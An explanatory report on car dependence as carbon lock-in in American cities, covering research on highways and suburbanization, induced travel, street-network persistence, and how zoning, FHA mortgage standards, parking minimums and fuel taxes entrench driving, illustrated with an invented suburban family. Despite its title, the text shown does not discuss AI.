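# Car-dependent cities as carbon lock-in, and what they suggest about dependence on AI

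## What car dependence is and what it means to be locked in

Car dependence means that ordinary needs such as work, school and food are hard to meet without a car, because the alternatives are missing or poor. The best-known examples are the suburbs that American and Australian cities added during the twentieth century. Since nearly all cars have run on gasoline or diesel, car dependence is also a climate problem. *Stuck in the driver's seat* (Cremer-Schulte, van Wee and Heinen, 2024) cites official figures showing that cars in the European Union produce 45.6 percent of transport's carbon dioxide and 14.4 percent of total emissions.

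An invented household illustrates car dependence. Two parents and their nine-year-old daughter live in a subdivision at the edge of an American city. One parent works at a hospital 12 miles away, the other at a warehouse 9 miles away in the opposite direction. A bus runs to the hospital from a stop 2 miles from the house, but the trip takes almost two hours and the last bus home leaves before the late shift ends. No bus goes to the warehouse. So both parents drive to work, in separate cars. The daughter takes a school bus to her school, which is 3 miles away along a four-lane road without a sidewalk. Today her swimming practice ends after the school bus has left, so a parent collects her on the way home from work. In the evening one parent drives another 3 miles to the supermarket, because a week's food for three people is too heavy to carry home on foot.

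The two commutes and the ride home from practice have no workable alternative to the car, but the morning trip to school already has one. Food falls in between. The family could use a delivery service, if one covers the subdivision, or make several trips on a sturdy bicycle, if someone is willing to share that road with trucks. Because alternatives vary in this way, Cremer-Schulte and colleagues treat dependence as a matter of degree, defining it as the extent to which a person cannot take part in activities at particular places, in a satisfactory way, without a car. They also concede that there is no sharp line between needs and wants. Swimming practice is less necessary than work, and while the parents need jobs, they may not need those two jobs.

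### Driving a lot and needing to drive

Car use and car ownership can both be high where dependence is low. A family living beside a tram line may own two cars and drive everywhere because they like driving. Dependence can also be high where use and ownership are low. If the suburban parents had to sell their cars to pay a debt, they would stop driving and could no longer get to the warehouse job. They would be as dependent on cars as before, and their dependence would be much more painful. Sierra Muñoz, Duboz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do we rely on cars?* that people in this position don't show up in any measure based on car use.

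The older idea of automobile dependence started from car use. In 1989 the Australian researchers Peter Newman and Jeffrey Kenworthy published an article on gasoline consumption in cities and a book, *Cities and Automobile Dependence*. They compared 32 large cities in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia. According to *Gasoline Consumption and Cities*, Urbanism Next's digest of the article, gasoline use was lower where people and jobs were closer together. City size did not explain the difference; car travel was, if anything, higher in the smaller cities. Newman and Kenworthy later described automobile dependence as the building of cities around cars. On this view, dependence is a property of a whole city, and fuel consumption is evidence of it. The comparison has two weaknesses. Gasoline per person and people per acre are both calculated from population, so part of the fall in gasoline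 use at higher densities would appear by arithmetic alone. A chart of these two variables also cannot separate the effect of density from the effects of income or fuel prices.

Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues, in *The political economy of car dependence*, instead define a transport system as car-dependent when heavy car use has become a key means of satisfying human needs and has largely displaced lower-carbon alternatives. A rich city whose residents choose to drive even though good trains run half-empty would look car-dependent if judged by its gasoline use, but much less so under this definition. The word "displaced" also implies a process over time. For example, as riders buy cars and leave the bus, the operator cuts the evening service, which gives the remaining riders a stronger reason to buy cars.

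Researchers have no agreed measure of car dependence. Sierra Muñoz and colleagues reviewed 64 studies that quantified it, and 37 of them inferred it from car use and ownership. Nine looked at accessibility, meaning what people can reach and by which modes. Six asked people how dependent they felt, and three modeled the choices open to a traveler. The other nine used the term only to explain something else, such as obesity or support for a congestion charge.

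Car dependence is hard to measure partly because researchers define it differently. They may attribute it to a territory, to an activity such as escorting children, or to a person. Some argue that a person who drives despite having good alternatives is more dependent than one who has none, which reverses the ordinary meaning of the word. The data also vary in quality. Statistical offices already count cars, but surveys of attitudes differ in their wording, and the hours and frequency of buses are hard to compare between cities. Researchers must also decide how bad a bus service can be before it no longer counts as an alternative. One possible cutoff is twice the driving time, but Cremer-Schulte and colleagues note that the traveler may draw the line elsewhere.

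The disagreement matters because the suburban household would probably score high on any of these measures while it has its cars, but zero on the most common one after selling them. Figures for car use are still useful for estimating fuel use and emissions, but they cannot show by themselves that people had no other way to travel.

### Path dependence and carbon lock-in

The usual explanation for why such a condition lasts is path dependence, a process in which earlier choices change the cost or availability of later ones. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur, who explained in the 1980s how an inefficient technology can survive for a long time as an industry standard. The stock example is the QWERTY keyboard, which lasted because typists had trained on it and manufacturers built machines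 for those typists. Used loosely, the term means only that history matters. The political scientist Margaret Levi, quoted in the same paper, uses it more strictly to mean that once a country or region has started down a track, reversal becomes very expensive. In her account, there will be other chances to choose, but the arrangements already in place make it hard to reverse the first choice.

Carbon lock-in is a form of path dependence in which equipment, institutions and behavior reinforce one another and keep carbon emissions going. Gregory Unruh introduced the concept in 2000 to explain why societies keep burning fossil fuels. He later co-wrote the standard review, *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), which divides lock-in into three types.

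Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from equipment that is expensive, lasts a long time and earns back its cost slowly. A coal plant can run for more than 50 years. Refineries, pipelines and gas stations also contribute to lock-in because they are worth little without vehicles that burn their product, so their owners have reason to defend those vehicles.

Institutional lock-in comes from laws, funding rules and organized interests. Seto and colleagues stress that it is usually deliberate. A technology may become dominant through an accident of timing, but people write rules to make an arrangement last, and those who benefit gain money and influence that they can use to protect the rules.

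Behavioral lock-in comes from habits, household commitments and social norms. A choice that someone once weighed, such as how to get to work, becomes automatic with repetition, and other people come to expect it.

The review uses the gasoline car as an example of how the three types of lock-in combine. Carmakers marketed cars and lobbied for highways and subsidies. The new roads served people's preference for private travel and strengthened it. Car travel made spread-out development possible, which then needed more roads, leaving governments less able to build mass transit and residents less inclined to ride it. Seto and colleagues conclude that strengthening one type of lock-in tends to strengthen the other two. The car example illustrates this broad claim but doesn't establish how strong each link is or whether it runs in the direction described. That requires evidence on roads, rules and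 drivers.

Lock-in is neither good nor bad in itself, or "normatively neutral", as Seto and colleagues put it. They judge carbon lock-in negatively because it blocks a change they consider desirable. As a counterexample, they cite a German law that rewarded investment in renewable energy. The law created an industry that then lobbied for it, and when the established power companies tried and failed to have the policy overturned, investors were reassured further. A city that grew up around a subway is also locked in, but in a way that limits driving. People can also disagree about whether a particular lock-in is good. Cheap and reliable energy has benefited the public in rich countries as well as the companies that sell it, and a homeowner who likes a large lot on a quiet street has reason to want the suburb to stay as it is.

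The part of the review most important for cars is about urban form, which means a settlement's street layout, its density and the distances between homes, jobs and services. Power plants last for decades, but some street patterns have lasted for hundreds or even thousands of years. Buildings last from 20 to 30 years in places like China to over a century in Australia and New Zealand, but a new building usually goes up on the old plot beside the old street. Seto and colleagues classify lock-in from urban form as infrastructural. This report gives it a separate name, spatial lock-in, because street grids last so much longer than cars.

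Streets clearly last a long time, but how much energy use they lock in is much less certain. In 2016, Seto and colleagues found only a handful of studies on the question. One of these, from 2011, estimated that travel on existing roads between existing buildings would add substantially to future emissions even with an ambitious effort to decarbonize transport. But the estimate depends on the assumption that people would keep traveling as much as before and by the same modes, which an argument for lock-in has to show.

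### Four factors behind a household's fuel

Transport researchers commonly split emissions into total distance traveled, the share of each mode, the energy each mode uses per mile and the carbon in its fuel. Mattioli and colleagues use this scheme to mark off what car dependence covers, namely the distance and the choice of mode. For a single household it helps to divide distance into two parts and to stop at fuel:

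fuel per week = trips × miles per trip × share of miles driven × gallons per mile

The invented family makes 30 trips in a working week. Twenty are commutes totaling 210 miles, eight are school bus rides totaling 24 miles, and two are the drive to the supermarket and back, which adds 6 miles. (The girl's two rides home from practice are part of a parent's commute.) The family travels 240 miles in all, an average of 8 miles per trip, and covers 216 of those miles, or 90 percent, by car. If the cars get 27 miles per gallon, they use 30 × 8 × 0.9 ÷ 27 = 8 gallons that week.

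Cars that went 54 miles on a gallon would bring this down to 4 gallons, and so would halving the distances. But making cars more efficient and shortening distances are very different tasks.

Fuel use per mile depends on the vehicle. Cars wear out much sooner than power plants, so this factor can change within years, but replacing a car that still works can be expensive. An assessment that Seto and colleagues cite estimated that displacing gasoline and diesel cars already on the road would take a carbon price of over $1,000 per ton of carbon dioxide, compared with at most $100 for coal plants. The estimate is at least ten years old, and the price of the alternatives has changed since.

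The length of each trip depends on where homes, jobs and shops are. The parents could shorten their own trips by moving closer to work, but another family would then move into the house and face the same distances. The subdivision as a whole would need less travel only if jobs and shops opened nearby or homes were built elsewhere, and both mostly happen one building at a time.

The number of trips depends on the household's obligations and changes as children grow up or a parent changes jobs. The share driven depends on habit and the available alternatives. A transit agency can start a bus route far sooner than a city can change its layout, though riders may be slow to notice the new route. The share driven also depends on distance, so the four factors are not independent. Many people will cycle 3 miles, but few will cycle 12. If every distance in the example were half as long, the family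 might drive only 70 percent of its miles, and the week's fuel would drop to about 3 gallons.

Mattioli and colleagues report that growth in distance travelled and shifts between modes of transport have historically raised emissions more than the two technical factors have. They also treat cars and oil as separate subjects, although the two are closely linked. Oil still supplied 94 percent of the energy used in road transport when they wrote, down from all of it in 1973. If everyone in a subdivision switched to electric cars, their cars would burn no gasoline, but they would need them just as much.

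### A test for lock-in

A practice is locked in to the extent that the difficulty of switching keeps it in place after the conditions that favored it have changed. If three-quarters of a town's residents drive to work, that figure alone does not show that they are locked in. We would expect them to keep driving if the conditions that favored it had not changed. And if they could easily switch but still drive, they probably prefer it.

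Popularity is a poor guide to lock-in. Almost everyone carries a mobile phone, but Seto and colleagues observe that people replace their handsets long before they wear out, so even owners of a common handset aren't locked in to it. The conditions that favored driving included cheap fuel, cheap land at the edge of the city and public money for roads. Lock-in is easier to judge where one of these conditions changed and researchers could see what drivers did next, and what it would have taken for them to do something else.

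The words "to the extent" are there because lock-in comes in degrees. Goldstein and colleagues describe a spectrum along which a situation can move over time, and add that how locked in it is can depend on the scale considered. For example, a family may be able to leave a suburb within a year even if the suburb itself stays the same for a century.

Suppose the price of gasoline doubles and the family keeps driving 216 miles a week. Their driving is locked in if there is still no bus to the warehouse and moving house would cost far more than the extra fuel. If a fast and frequent bus now stops at the corner and the parents still drive because they enjoy it, they use just as much gasoline, but they do so by preference.

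## How highways spread cities out and why the layout stays

The parents in the invented household live 9 and 12 miles from work because fast roads make those trips quick. Suppose a commuter will travel half an hour to work. At 20 miles an hour she can live up to 10 miles from her job, and at 40 miles an hour up to 20 miles. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, so the land within her reach grows from about 310 square miles to about 1,260. One new highway adds less than that, because it speeds up trips in only a couple of directions, but much of the land it brings within reach is cheap farmland.

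Builders can then offer a large lot for the price of a small one closer in, and some households choose the large lot. Employers also have reason to move out, since their workers have moved and a warehouse beside a highway no longer depends on a downtown rail yard. Once jobs have spread out too, many commutes run from one suburb to another, and a bus network whose routes all meet downtown does little for those trips.

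Low density also leaves a bus route with fewer riders. If people will walk a quarter of a mile to a stop, a mile of route serves about half a square mile. That is 5,000 people at a density of 10,000 per square mile, but only 1,000 at 2,000 per square mile. An operator that loses fares may run a bus every half hour instead of every 15 minutes, and a rider who turns up at random then waits 15 minutes on average rather than seven and a half. Some riders buy cars, the operator loses more fares, and new households need a car from the start. Even a well-funded bus is always slower than a car on a congested road, as Brooks and Denoeux (2021) point out, because it sits in the same traffic and also stops for passengers.

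Each step in this chain is plausible, but some could have only small effects. Of these effects, economists have been especially careful to measure how many people highways moved out of central cities and how much driving new lanes cause.

### Streetcars, streets and the 1956 highway act

American cities began to spread out before most people owned cars. In Los Angeles, a rail network helped produce the scattered layout that later suited driving. By the 1910s it was one of the largest urban rail networks in the world, according to *Vestiges of Transit* (Brooks and Lutz, 2011). Henry Huntington, who ran the Pacific Electric trolleys, built hundreds of subdivisions at the edge of the city and connected them to downtown by rail. KCET's *Riding the Big Red Car* (2014) describes how the lines opened suburban living to working-class residents. But Huntington built so many subdivisions that trains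 to and from downtown could not connect them to each other. People who could afford cars found it easier to drive, according to Planetizen's *The Inevitable Rise of the Auto and Fall of the Streetcar in Los Angeles*. New streetcar construction stopped by 1922, and the last lines closed in 1963.

Motorists also had to gain control of the streets. In the early 1920s people still walked, played and sold things in the roadway, and drivers killed many of them. In 1923 Cincinnati voters rejected a proposal to fit every car with a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour, after car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against it. During the same decade cities passed ordinances that confined pedestrians to crosswalks, and motor clubs popularized the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed elsewhere. Cars also took space from streetcars, which slowed down as traffic grew because they could not steer around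 it.

General Motors alone does not explain the end of the streetcar, although a popular account blames the company. It and several other suppliers, including Firestone and Standard Oil of California, invested in National City Lines, a holding company that bought transit systems in dozens of cities and replaced many of their streetcars with buses. In 1949 a federal jury convicted the suppliers of conspiring to monopolize the sale of buses and supplies to those systems, but acquitted them of conspiring to monopolize transit itself. Their involvement explains why certain cities bought particular companies' buses and tires, and perhaps why some gave up their streetcars when they did, but not why riders were leaving. Los Angeles had stopped building lines long before National City Lines arrived, and streetcars also disappeared from cities where the holding company never owned anything.

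The switch to buses made transit easier to take away, because planners can cancel a bus route almost as easily as they can change it. Brooks and Denoeux count the ability to reroute a bus at once as an advantage over a subway.

Cities were already spreading out before the federal highways were built. In 1944 Congress ordered a plan for a national system that would connect the main cities and industrial centers and serve defense. According to *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007), the law did not mention local commuting. The roads commissioner approved a 37,324-mile plan in 1947, but little federal money followed until the 1956 Federal-Aid Highway Act, which enlarged the system to 41,000 miles and committed the federal government to paying 90 percent of the construction cost. The 139 metropolitan areas that Baum-Snow studied had a total of 161 miles of such highways in 1950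 and 16,716 miles in 1990.

### How much of the spread came from highways

Between 1950 and 1990, the population of the central cities in those 139 areas fell 17 percent, from 44.7 million to 37.1 million, while the population of the metropolitan areas as a whole grew 72 percent. Baum-Snow counts only the land inside each city's 1950 boundary, because more than half of the cities later annexed suburbs. State and local governments built some roads because residents were already moving out, so comparing areas that got many highways with areas that got few would not show whether the highways caused the movement.

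Baum-Snow addressed this by using the 1947 plan as an instrument, meaning something that affected how many highways an area got but had no other connection with people leaving its center. Some areas had several planned highways because they lay between other large cities. The areas that grew fastest in the 1940s ended up with more highways, but the plan had not given them more. The number of planned highways also does not predict which central cities gained or lost people between 1910 and 1950, before the roads existed. If the planners had been anticipating suburban growth or responding to an existing decline, these comparisons should show some sign of it.

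He counted "rays", each one a highway running from the downtown business district out past the city boundary, so a highway passing through the city counts as two. Each ray lowered the central city's population by about 9 percent, so a highway through the center lowered it by about 18 percent. The effect was only half as large over the first 20 years as over the full 40, which makes sense if people move when they change jobs or have children rather than when a road opens.

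Baum-Snow calculated from these estimates that without the interstates the central cities would have grown by 8 percent, to about 48 million people in 1990. That is 11 million more than they had. The effect is big, but most of the shift to the suburbs would have happened anyway. The central cities' share of the metropolitan population fell from 48 percent in 1950 to 23 percent in 1990. In the calculation without interstates, and with the same metropolitan total, it would still have fallen to about 30 percent. Baum-Snow attributes about a third of the relative decline to highways. He mentions race, crime and the desegregation of city schools as other reasons researchers have found for the move to the suburbs.

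Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008), in *Highway Penetration of Central Cities*, accept the statistics but think the resulting estimate is implausible. Households shrank after 1950, so 8 percent more people would have needed about 40 percent more homes inside the old boundaries. They write that no fully built-up central city has ever become that much denser. They also object to the theory behind the estimate, which assumes that everyone works downtown. In the largest metropolitan areas, fewer than 10 percent of jobs were downtown in 2000 and most people commuted between places outside it, so a highway could help suburbs grow without going near the center.

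Their main evidence is from Western Europe, where many cities never built a highway into the core. They listed 42 built-up central cities that once had at least 400,000 people and compared each city's highest population with its population around 1990. The 17 cities with a central highway lost a median of 0.62 percent a year from their peak, compared with 0.73 percent for the 25 without one.

That comparison shows that cities can lose population without central highways, but not that highways made no difference. A city measured from its peak population can't show growth, and the table doesn't account for how fast each region was growing or why some cities got highways and others did not. Baum-Snow used the 1947 plan to avoid those problems. The point about housing is harder to answer, because his estimate comes from comparing areas with more and fewer highways, and a country with no interstates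 lies well outside that comparison. Cox and colleagues accept that central cities would perhaps have shrunk less without the highways, so the disagreement is about how much less. The direction of the effect is more certain than the 8 percent estimate.

Jobs moved out even faster than homes. Central cities had half of the jobs in these metropolitan areas in 1950 (20 million of 40 million), but less than a third in 1990 (27 million of 87 million). Baum-Snow cannot say whether employers followed workers or workers followed employers. Either way, the family in the subdivision lives 9 miles from the warehouse, which is nowhere near downtown.

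### More road, more driving

People who stay in the same home may also drive more once a road is faster. Researchers call the extra driving caused by added road capacity "induced travel". Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured it on the interstates of 228 American metropolitan areas, using traffic records from 1983, 1993 and 2003.

In their preferred estimate, one percent more interstate lane-miles leads to 1.03 percent more driving on those interstates. Earlier studies, mostly of single states or small groups of counties, had generally found increases of 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

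New lanes relieve congestion only if driving grows by a smaller percentage than lane-miles do. Suppose a metropolitan area has 1,000 lane-miles of interstate on which people drive 10 million miles a day, so each lane carries 10,000 vehicles a day. The state then adds 100 lane-miles, or 10 percent. With an elasticity of 1.03, driving rises by 10.3 percent to 11.03 million miles, and each lane still carries about 10,000 vehicles. With an elasticity of 0.5, driving rises by only 5 percent, and traffic in each lane falls to about 9,550. The lanes fill because slow traffic had kept some drivers away. They come back when the road speeds up, until it is about as slow as before. Their extra trips are worth something to them, so a road that fills up again hasn't necessarily failed, even though traffic moves no faster.

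Duranton and Turner faced the same problem of cause and effect as Baum-Snow. They used the 1947 plan along with two older maps, one of railroads in 1898 and one of explorers' routes between 1835 and 1850. Modern interstates often follow these older routes, which were not chosen to serve commuters in 1983. The plan alone gives an elasticity of 1.10, the railroads 1.03 and the explorers' routes 0.75. The combined estimate has a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.25. So "about 10 percent more driving for 10 percent more lanes" is a fair summary, but the range also includes values at which new lanes relieve congestion a little. The estimates also decline somewhat from 1983 to 2003, though the change is small enough to be chance.

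The 10 percent applies to driving on interstates. Interstates carry about 24 percent of all driving in American urban areas. Total driving would therefore rise by about 2.5 percent even if none of the new traffic had shifted from other roads. Travel surveys show that households already living there would increase their driving by about one percent.

Duranton and Turner tried to trace where the new interstate traffic comes from, though their estimates for each source are less certain than the total increase. Trucks and other commercial vehicles account for 19 to 29 percent of it, existing residents driving more for 9 to 39 percent, and new residents attracted by the better roads for 5 to 21 percent. Traffic from other roads makes up at most 10 percent and possibly none. Together, the four sources explain between a third and nearly all of the increase, so as much as two-thirds of it may have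 no known source.

New lanes also explain little of the growth in traffic between 1983 and 2003. Interstate lane-miles in an average area rose by about 12 percent, which at an elasticity of 1.03 would have raised interstate driving by about 13 percent. Interstate driving actually more than doubled. Most of the increase came from more cars using each existing lane. Population growth accounts for some of it, and the spread of homes and jobs along existing roads may account for more, although these data cannot show that.

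Duranton and Turner found that areas with more buses had no less interstate driving than similar areas with fewer. They again argue that if a bus takes some drivers off the road, others fill the space. Their data cover almost only buses, since few American areas had much rail, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect for subways. But it complicates the account of declining transit, because if adding buses doesn't reduce total driving, canceling them may not add much to it. People without cars lose most when a route closes, and they may make fewer trips instead of driving more, in which case car dependence would deepen without raising traffic counts.

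### Why the layout stays

Streetcars that no longer run shaped part of Los Angeles, which makes the city an unusual test of how long a layout lasts. In *Vestiges of Transit*, Brooks and Lutz (2019) found that neighborhoods near the old stops are still noticeably denser. They measured the distance from each of the county's 2.3 million properties to the nearest former line, as they explain in Zócalo Public Square's *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods*, and compared neighborhood densities. They conclude that the streetcars' influence has not faded since the last one ran. In an earlier draft of the paper, Brooks and Lutz (2016) had reported that the pattern had grown stronger.

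Streetcar companies chose their routes, and some of the land along them might have filled up anyway because it was flat or close to downtown. Comparing properties by their distance from the streetcar cannot settle this. But an advantage that came only from riding the streetcar should have weakened after the streetcar left. Brooks and Lutz think the old lines helped coordinate later development, as new shops and apartments went where others already stood and officials wrote land-use rules to fit what was there. According to the UCLA Lewis Center (2019), density in Los Angeles still follows the modern transit system less closely than the old streetcar stops, though the modern system has had less time to shape development and has faced stricter zoning.

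This is good evidence that layouts persist, but it also shows a limit to what they lock in. The areas near the old stops stayed dense while their residents switched from streetcars to cars and buses. A dense district can work with cars or transit, but a subdivision like the family's has too few people near each stop for frequent transit, so switching from cars to transit is much harder there.

Street patterns are harder to change than density. London rebuilt on almost the same streets after the fire of 1666, as did San Francisco after the earthquake of 1906. *A century of sprawl in the United States* (Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, 2015) gives two reasons why a dead-end street usually remains one. Opening it up means buying and demolishing houses, and the neighbors don't want the traffic. On a dead-end street, a shop 300 yards behind a family's back fence may be a mile and a half away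 by road, which is too far to walk with groceries but an easy drive.

Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball measured sprawl by how well streets connect. Their main measure is nodal degree, the number of streets that meet at a point. A crossroads scores 4, a T-junction 3 and a dead end 1. A hypothetical neighborhood with two crossroads, five T-junctions and three dead ends totals 26 over ten points, an average of 2.6. If one of the dead ends had been built as a T-junction instead, the average would be 2.8. A perfect grid scores close to 4.

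They dated streets by the age of the properties along them and reconstructed the network from 1920 to 2012. New streets became less connected from the mid-1920s, before the postwar era of mass car ownership, and the decline sped up after 1950. The average for new streets was lowest around 1994, at about 2.60, the same as in the invented neighborhood. By 2012 it had risen to about 2.83, roughly the level of the 1960s.

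The recovery applied to new streets, which are a small part of the total. Even after 1994, new streets were less connected than the existing ones, which included the old downtown grids, so the network as a whole kept getting less connected. New streets did not catch up with the existing average until around 2012.

Fuel prices do not explain the turn toward better-connected streets very well. It came before gasoline prices rose after 2000, and the price spike around 1980 brought no such turn. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball suggest that fashion and policy among planners may have mattered more. Architects and planners who favored walkable neighborhoods founded the Congress for the New Urbanism in 1993, and in 1998 Dallas adopted a plan that called for grids with few cul-de-sacs. Dallas improved a good deal, but Portland, Oregon, which had discouraged cul-de-sacs for longer, did not stand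 out among metropolitan areas, so the evidence for policy is only suggestive. Places that started with poorly connected streets have also tended to add more of them. A developer extending a neighborhood of cul-de-sacs has few through streets to join.

Street layout is another case where moving away from car dependence is harder than moving toward it. A grid, like the one covering most of central Los Angeles, leaves more options open. McGill University's *Has the U.S. turned a corner toward less urban sprawl?* contrasts it with neighborhoods full of cul-de-sacs, which will be almost impossible to make denser as population grows.

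Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2019), in *A global assessment of street-network sprawl*, extended the work to all 46 million kilometers of mapped streets in the world. Their index combines nodal degree with measures of how roundabout routes are, how much streets bend, and how often there is only one way to reach a place. In a paper the next year, they found a worldwide trend toward less connected streets, in contrast to the American recovery. They warn that today's street patterns could lock in energy use and emissions for a century or more, according to Architexturez's *Street network patterns reveal worrying worldwide trend towards urban sprawl* (2020). A century is a cautious guess for how long the streets will last, but how long the emissions last depends on what people drive.

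### The emissions an existing layout commits

The economists Céline Guivarch and Stéphane Hallegatte made the 2011 estimate that Seto and colleagues cite for future travel between existing buildings. Earlier calculations of committed emissions had added up what existing power plants, factories and vehicles would emit before they wore out. Guivarch and Hallegatte argued that this left out replacement cars, because when a gasoline car wears out, its owner still lives and works in the same places and so buys another.

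The invented family's example shows that total fuel use depends heavily on which cars replace the current ones. The family's cars cover 216 miles a week and burn 8 gallons, or 416 gallons a year. If the house stands for 50 years and everyone who lives there drives the same distance in the same kind of car, they will burn 20,800 gallons. If the occupants switch to electric cars after ten years, they will burn only 4,160 gallons in total, while still driving more than 11,000 miles a year. Any remaining emissions from their driving will come from making the cars and generating the electricity.

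The distance people drive is also less fixed than the street map. Interstate traffic per lane nearly doubled between 1983 and 2003, while the lanes hardly changed, and it could in principle fall in the same way. As long as homes, jobs and streets stay where they are, many trips have a minimum length, but people could still make fewer of them.

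## How zoning, mortgage and parking rules require building for cars

The hypothetical family would drive less if a grocer opened on their corner or someone built apartments beside the hospital, but many American suburbs prohibit both. Councils and federal agencies wrote rules to suit the spread-out neighborhoods of one period, and later builders had to follow them even if their customers wanted something else. This institutional lock-in works through zoning, mortgage standards, parking requirements and the way governments pay for roads.

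### Zoning by use

Zoning divides a municipality into districts and sets what owners may build in each. American cities began adopting it in the early 1900s, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it as constitutional in *Euclid v. Ambler* in 1926. Euclid, Ohio, was a village of fewer than 10,000 people at the edge of Cleveland, and most of its land was farmland. In 1922 its council sorted land uses into six classes. The first allowed detached houses for one family, along with parks, farms and suburban railway stations. The second added two-family houses, the third apartment buildings, and the fourth shops and offices. Factories came last. Each district also allowed the uses in the classes before it, so an owner could build a house in the factory district but not a shop in a district of houses.

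Ambler Realty owned 68 acres that it claimed were worth $10,000 an acre if sold for industry, as it hoped, and at most $2,500 if limited to homes. A federal judge ruled for the company in 1924. According to Case Western Reserve University, Ambler might have won in the Supreme Court too if Alfred Bettman, a Cincinnati lawyer, had not sought a rehearing and filed a persuasive brief for the village.

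Justice George Sutherland wrote that courts must defer to local lawmakers when the merits of a zoning classification are "fairly debatable". He found it easy to justify keeping factories away from homes, but called the exclusion of shops and apartments the serious question in the case. He wrote that an apartment house among detached houses is very often "a mere parasite" on the open space around it. The harms he listed included parked and moving cars, which would take over streets where children played. Cities thus gained the power to keep apartments out, partly because apartments brought cars. When cities used that power, they spread homes out and made more people need cars.

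None of Ambler's land was in the one-family class, so the Court did not rule on that class directly. It also left owners free to challenge particular restrictions on their own land. But the Court's reasoning about apartments applied equally to one-family districts, and cities across the country created them. The decision still stands, but it permits this kind of zoning without requiring it, so a council can repeal its own rules and a state legislature can override them.

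### Federal mortgage standards

Congress created the Federal Housing Administration in 1934 to revive lending and construction during the Depression. The agency insured lenders against loss, which let them offer mortgages with small down payments and long repayment periods. Its standards were voluntary for builders, but buyers could not get an insured loan for a house that didn't meet them, which made the house harder to sell.

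In its underwriting manual, the agency told valuers to rate the neighborhood as well as the house and to mark down places where homes and businesses mixed. It favored zoning and deed restrictions that would keep a neighborhood as it was. For subdivisions, it recommended curved streets and cul-de-sacs over grids, and these street patterns later proved the hardest to change. Research reviewed by Mattioli and colleagues describes a bias toward spacious suburban houses and against city centers, and interprets it as a way to create demand for cars, household goods and oil.

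In the same assessment, the manual treated the arrival of "inharmonious racial groups" as a threat to property values and recommended deed restrictions to keep them out. The agency insured few mortgages for Black families or in Black neighborhoods. As jobs moved to the suburbs, they became harder to reach for the people this policy kept from living nearby. In 1948 the Supreme Court barred courts from enforcing racial restrictions in deeds, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racial discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. The racial rules no longer have legal force, but the subdivisions they shaped remain.

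It is hard to say how many suburban houses would have been built without the agency. Incomes were rising, land at the edge of cities was cheap, and many families would have moved to the suburbs with an ordinary mortgage. The agency's standards had a clearer effect on what builders offered, because builders who departed from the approved pattern lost customers.

### Parking by the square foot

American cities began requiring parking with new buildings mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Mass Transit's *Could Boston be the next big city to scrap parking minimums?* These parking minimums usually require a set number of spaces per home or per 1,000 square feet of shop space. In October 2026 Omaha reduced its minimum for new housing to one space per home, whether a studio apartment or a townhouse, according to 3 News Now's *Omaha Lowers Minimum Parking Requirements for New Housing Developments*.

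Even one parking space takes up a lot of land. Suppose a builder has a 40,000-square-foot lot, slightly less than an acre, and leaves 10,000 square feet for yards and paths. She plans a three-story building. Each apartment, with its share of halls and stairs, has 900 square feet of floor and so takes up 300 square feet of ground. A parking space is only about 9 feet by 18, but with its share of the aisle and driveway it also takes up about 300 square feet.

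| Spaces required per apartment | Ground needed per apartment | Apartments on the lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 sq ft | 100 |
| 1 | 600 sq ft | 50 |
| 2 | 900 sq ft | 33 |

Under Omaha's rule, parking covers as much ground as the building. Requiring two spaces per apartment, as suburbs commonly do, would cut the number of apartments by another third.

Lower density makes walks longer. If a small grocery needs 1,000 apartments nearby to stay open, ten such lots are enough without parking, but it takes 20 lots with one space per apartment and about 30 with two. Distance grows with the square root of area, so the longest walk to the grocery increases by about 40 percent with one space per apartment and 70 percent with two. The grocery also needs parking. At a typical suburban ratio of four spaces per 1,000 square feet, a 10,000-square-foot shop must have 12,000 square feet of asphalt, and customers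 on foot often have to cross it to reach the door.

The table overstates the rule's effect wherever builders would provide parking anyway, as most in Omaha probably would. A builder can also save land by putting the cars in a garage, but garages are expensive. Mass Transit gives a real estate board's estimates for Boston of around $40,000 per space above ground and $100,000 below. That cost can stop a small building from going ahead.

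Donald Shoup, an economist who taught urban planning at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known case against these rules in *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005). He found that planners often copied their numbers from other cities or relied on counts of parked cars at the busiest hour, largely from suburban sites with free parking and little transit. Free parking led more people to drive, which raised the counts. Cities then required enough spaces for that many cars, which kept parking plentiful and free. Drivers didn't pay for the space when they used it, so the cost went into rents and shop prices, which people without cars paid too. About 34 percent of Boston households have no car.

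Shoup wanted cities to drop parking minimums and charge enough for curb parking to keep a few spaces on each block empty. Charging for curb parking addresses a common objection to dropping the minimums, that tenants without a space will fill the neighbors' streets. It is also harder to pass, because residents who now park on the street for free would have to pay.

Another objection is that tenants save nothing when a city drops its parking requirement. In KCUR's *Kansas City cut parking minimums to help small businesses* (2026), Chris Koch, the president of a neighborhood association, points out that landlords already charge separately for parking, from $25 to $110. If the higher fee is monthly, it brings in $1,320 a year, while the interest on a $40,000 garage space at 5 percent is $2,000. Rent most likely covers the difference. Koch's argument is stronger for a surface lot on cheap land,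 where a fee might cover the whole cost.

### Fuel taxes for roads

The 1956 highway act also created the Highway Trust Fund, which reserved federal fuel taxes for highways, so more driving raised more money for roads. Congress began letting some of the money go to transit in the 1970s and set up a separate transit account in 1982. Since the late 1990s, transit has received 2.86 cents of the 18.4-cent federal tax on a gallon of gasoline, and nearly all the rest has gone to highways. On the family's 416 gallons a year, that is about $12 for transit and $64 for highways. Many states also reserve their own fuel taxes for roads, some through their constitutions.

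Since 2008, federal fuel taxes have fallen short of what the reserved road fund spends, and Congress has repeatedly made up the difference from general revenue. The fair argument for reserving the money is that drivers pay for what they use, but the fund now protects road spending that they no longer fully pay for. Mattioli and colleagues describe such protection from competing priorities as a key goal of the road lobby, which includes carmakers, oil companies, construction firms and motoring clubs. Once governments have earmarked the money, these groups may not need to lobby much for road spending.

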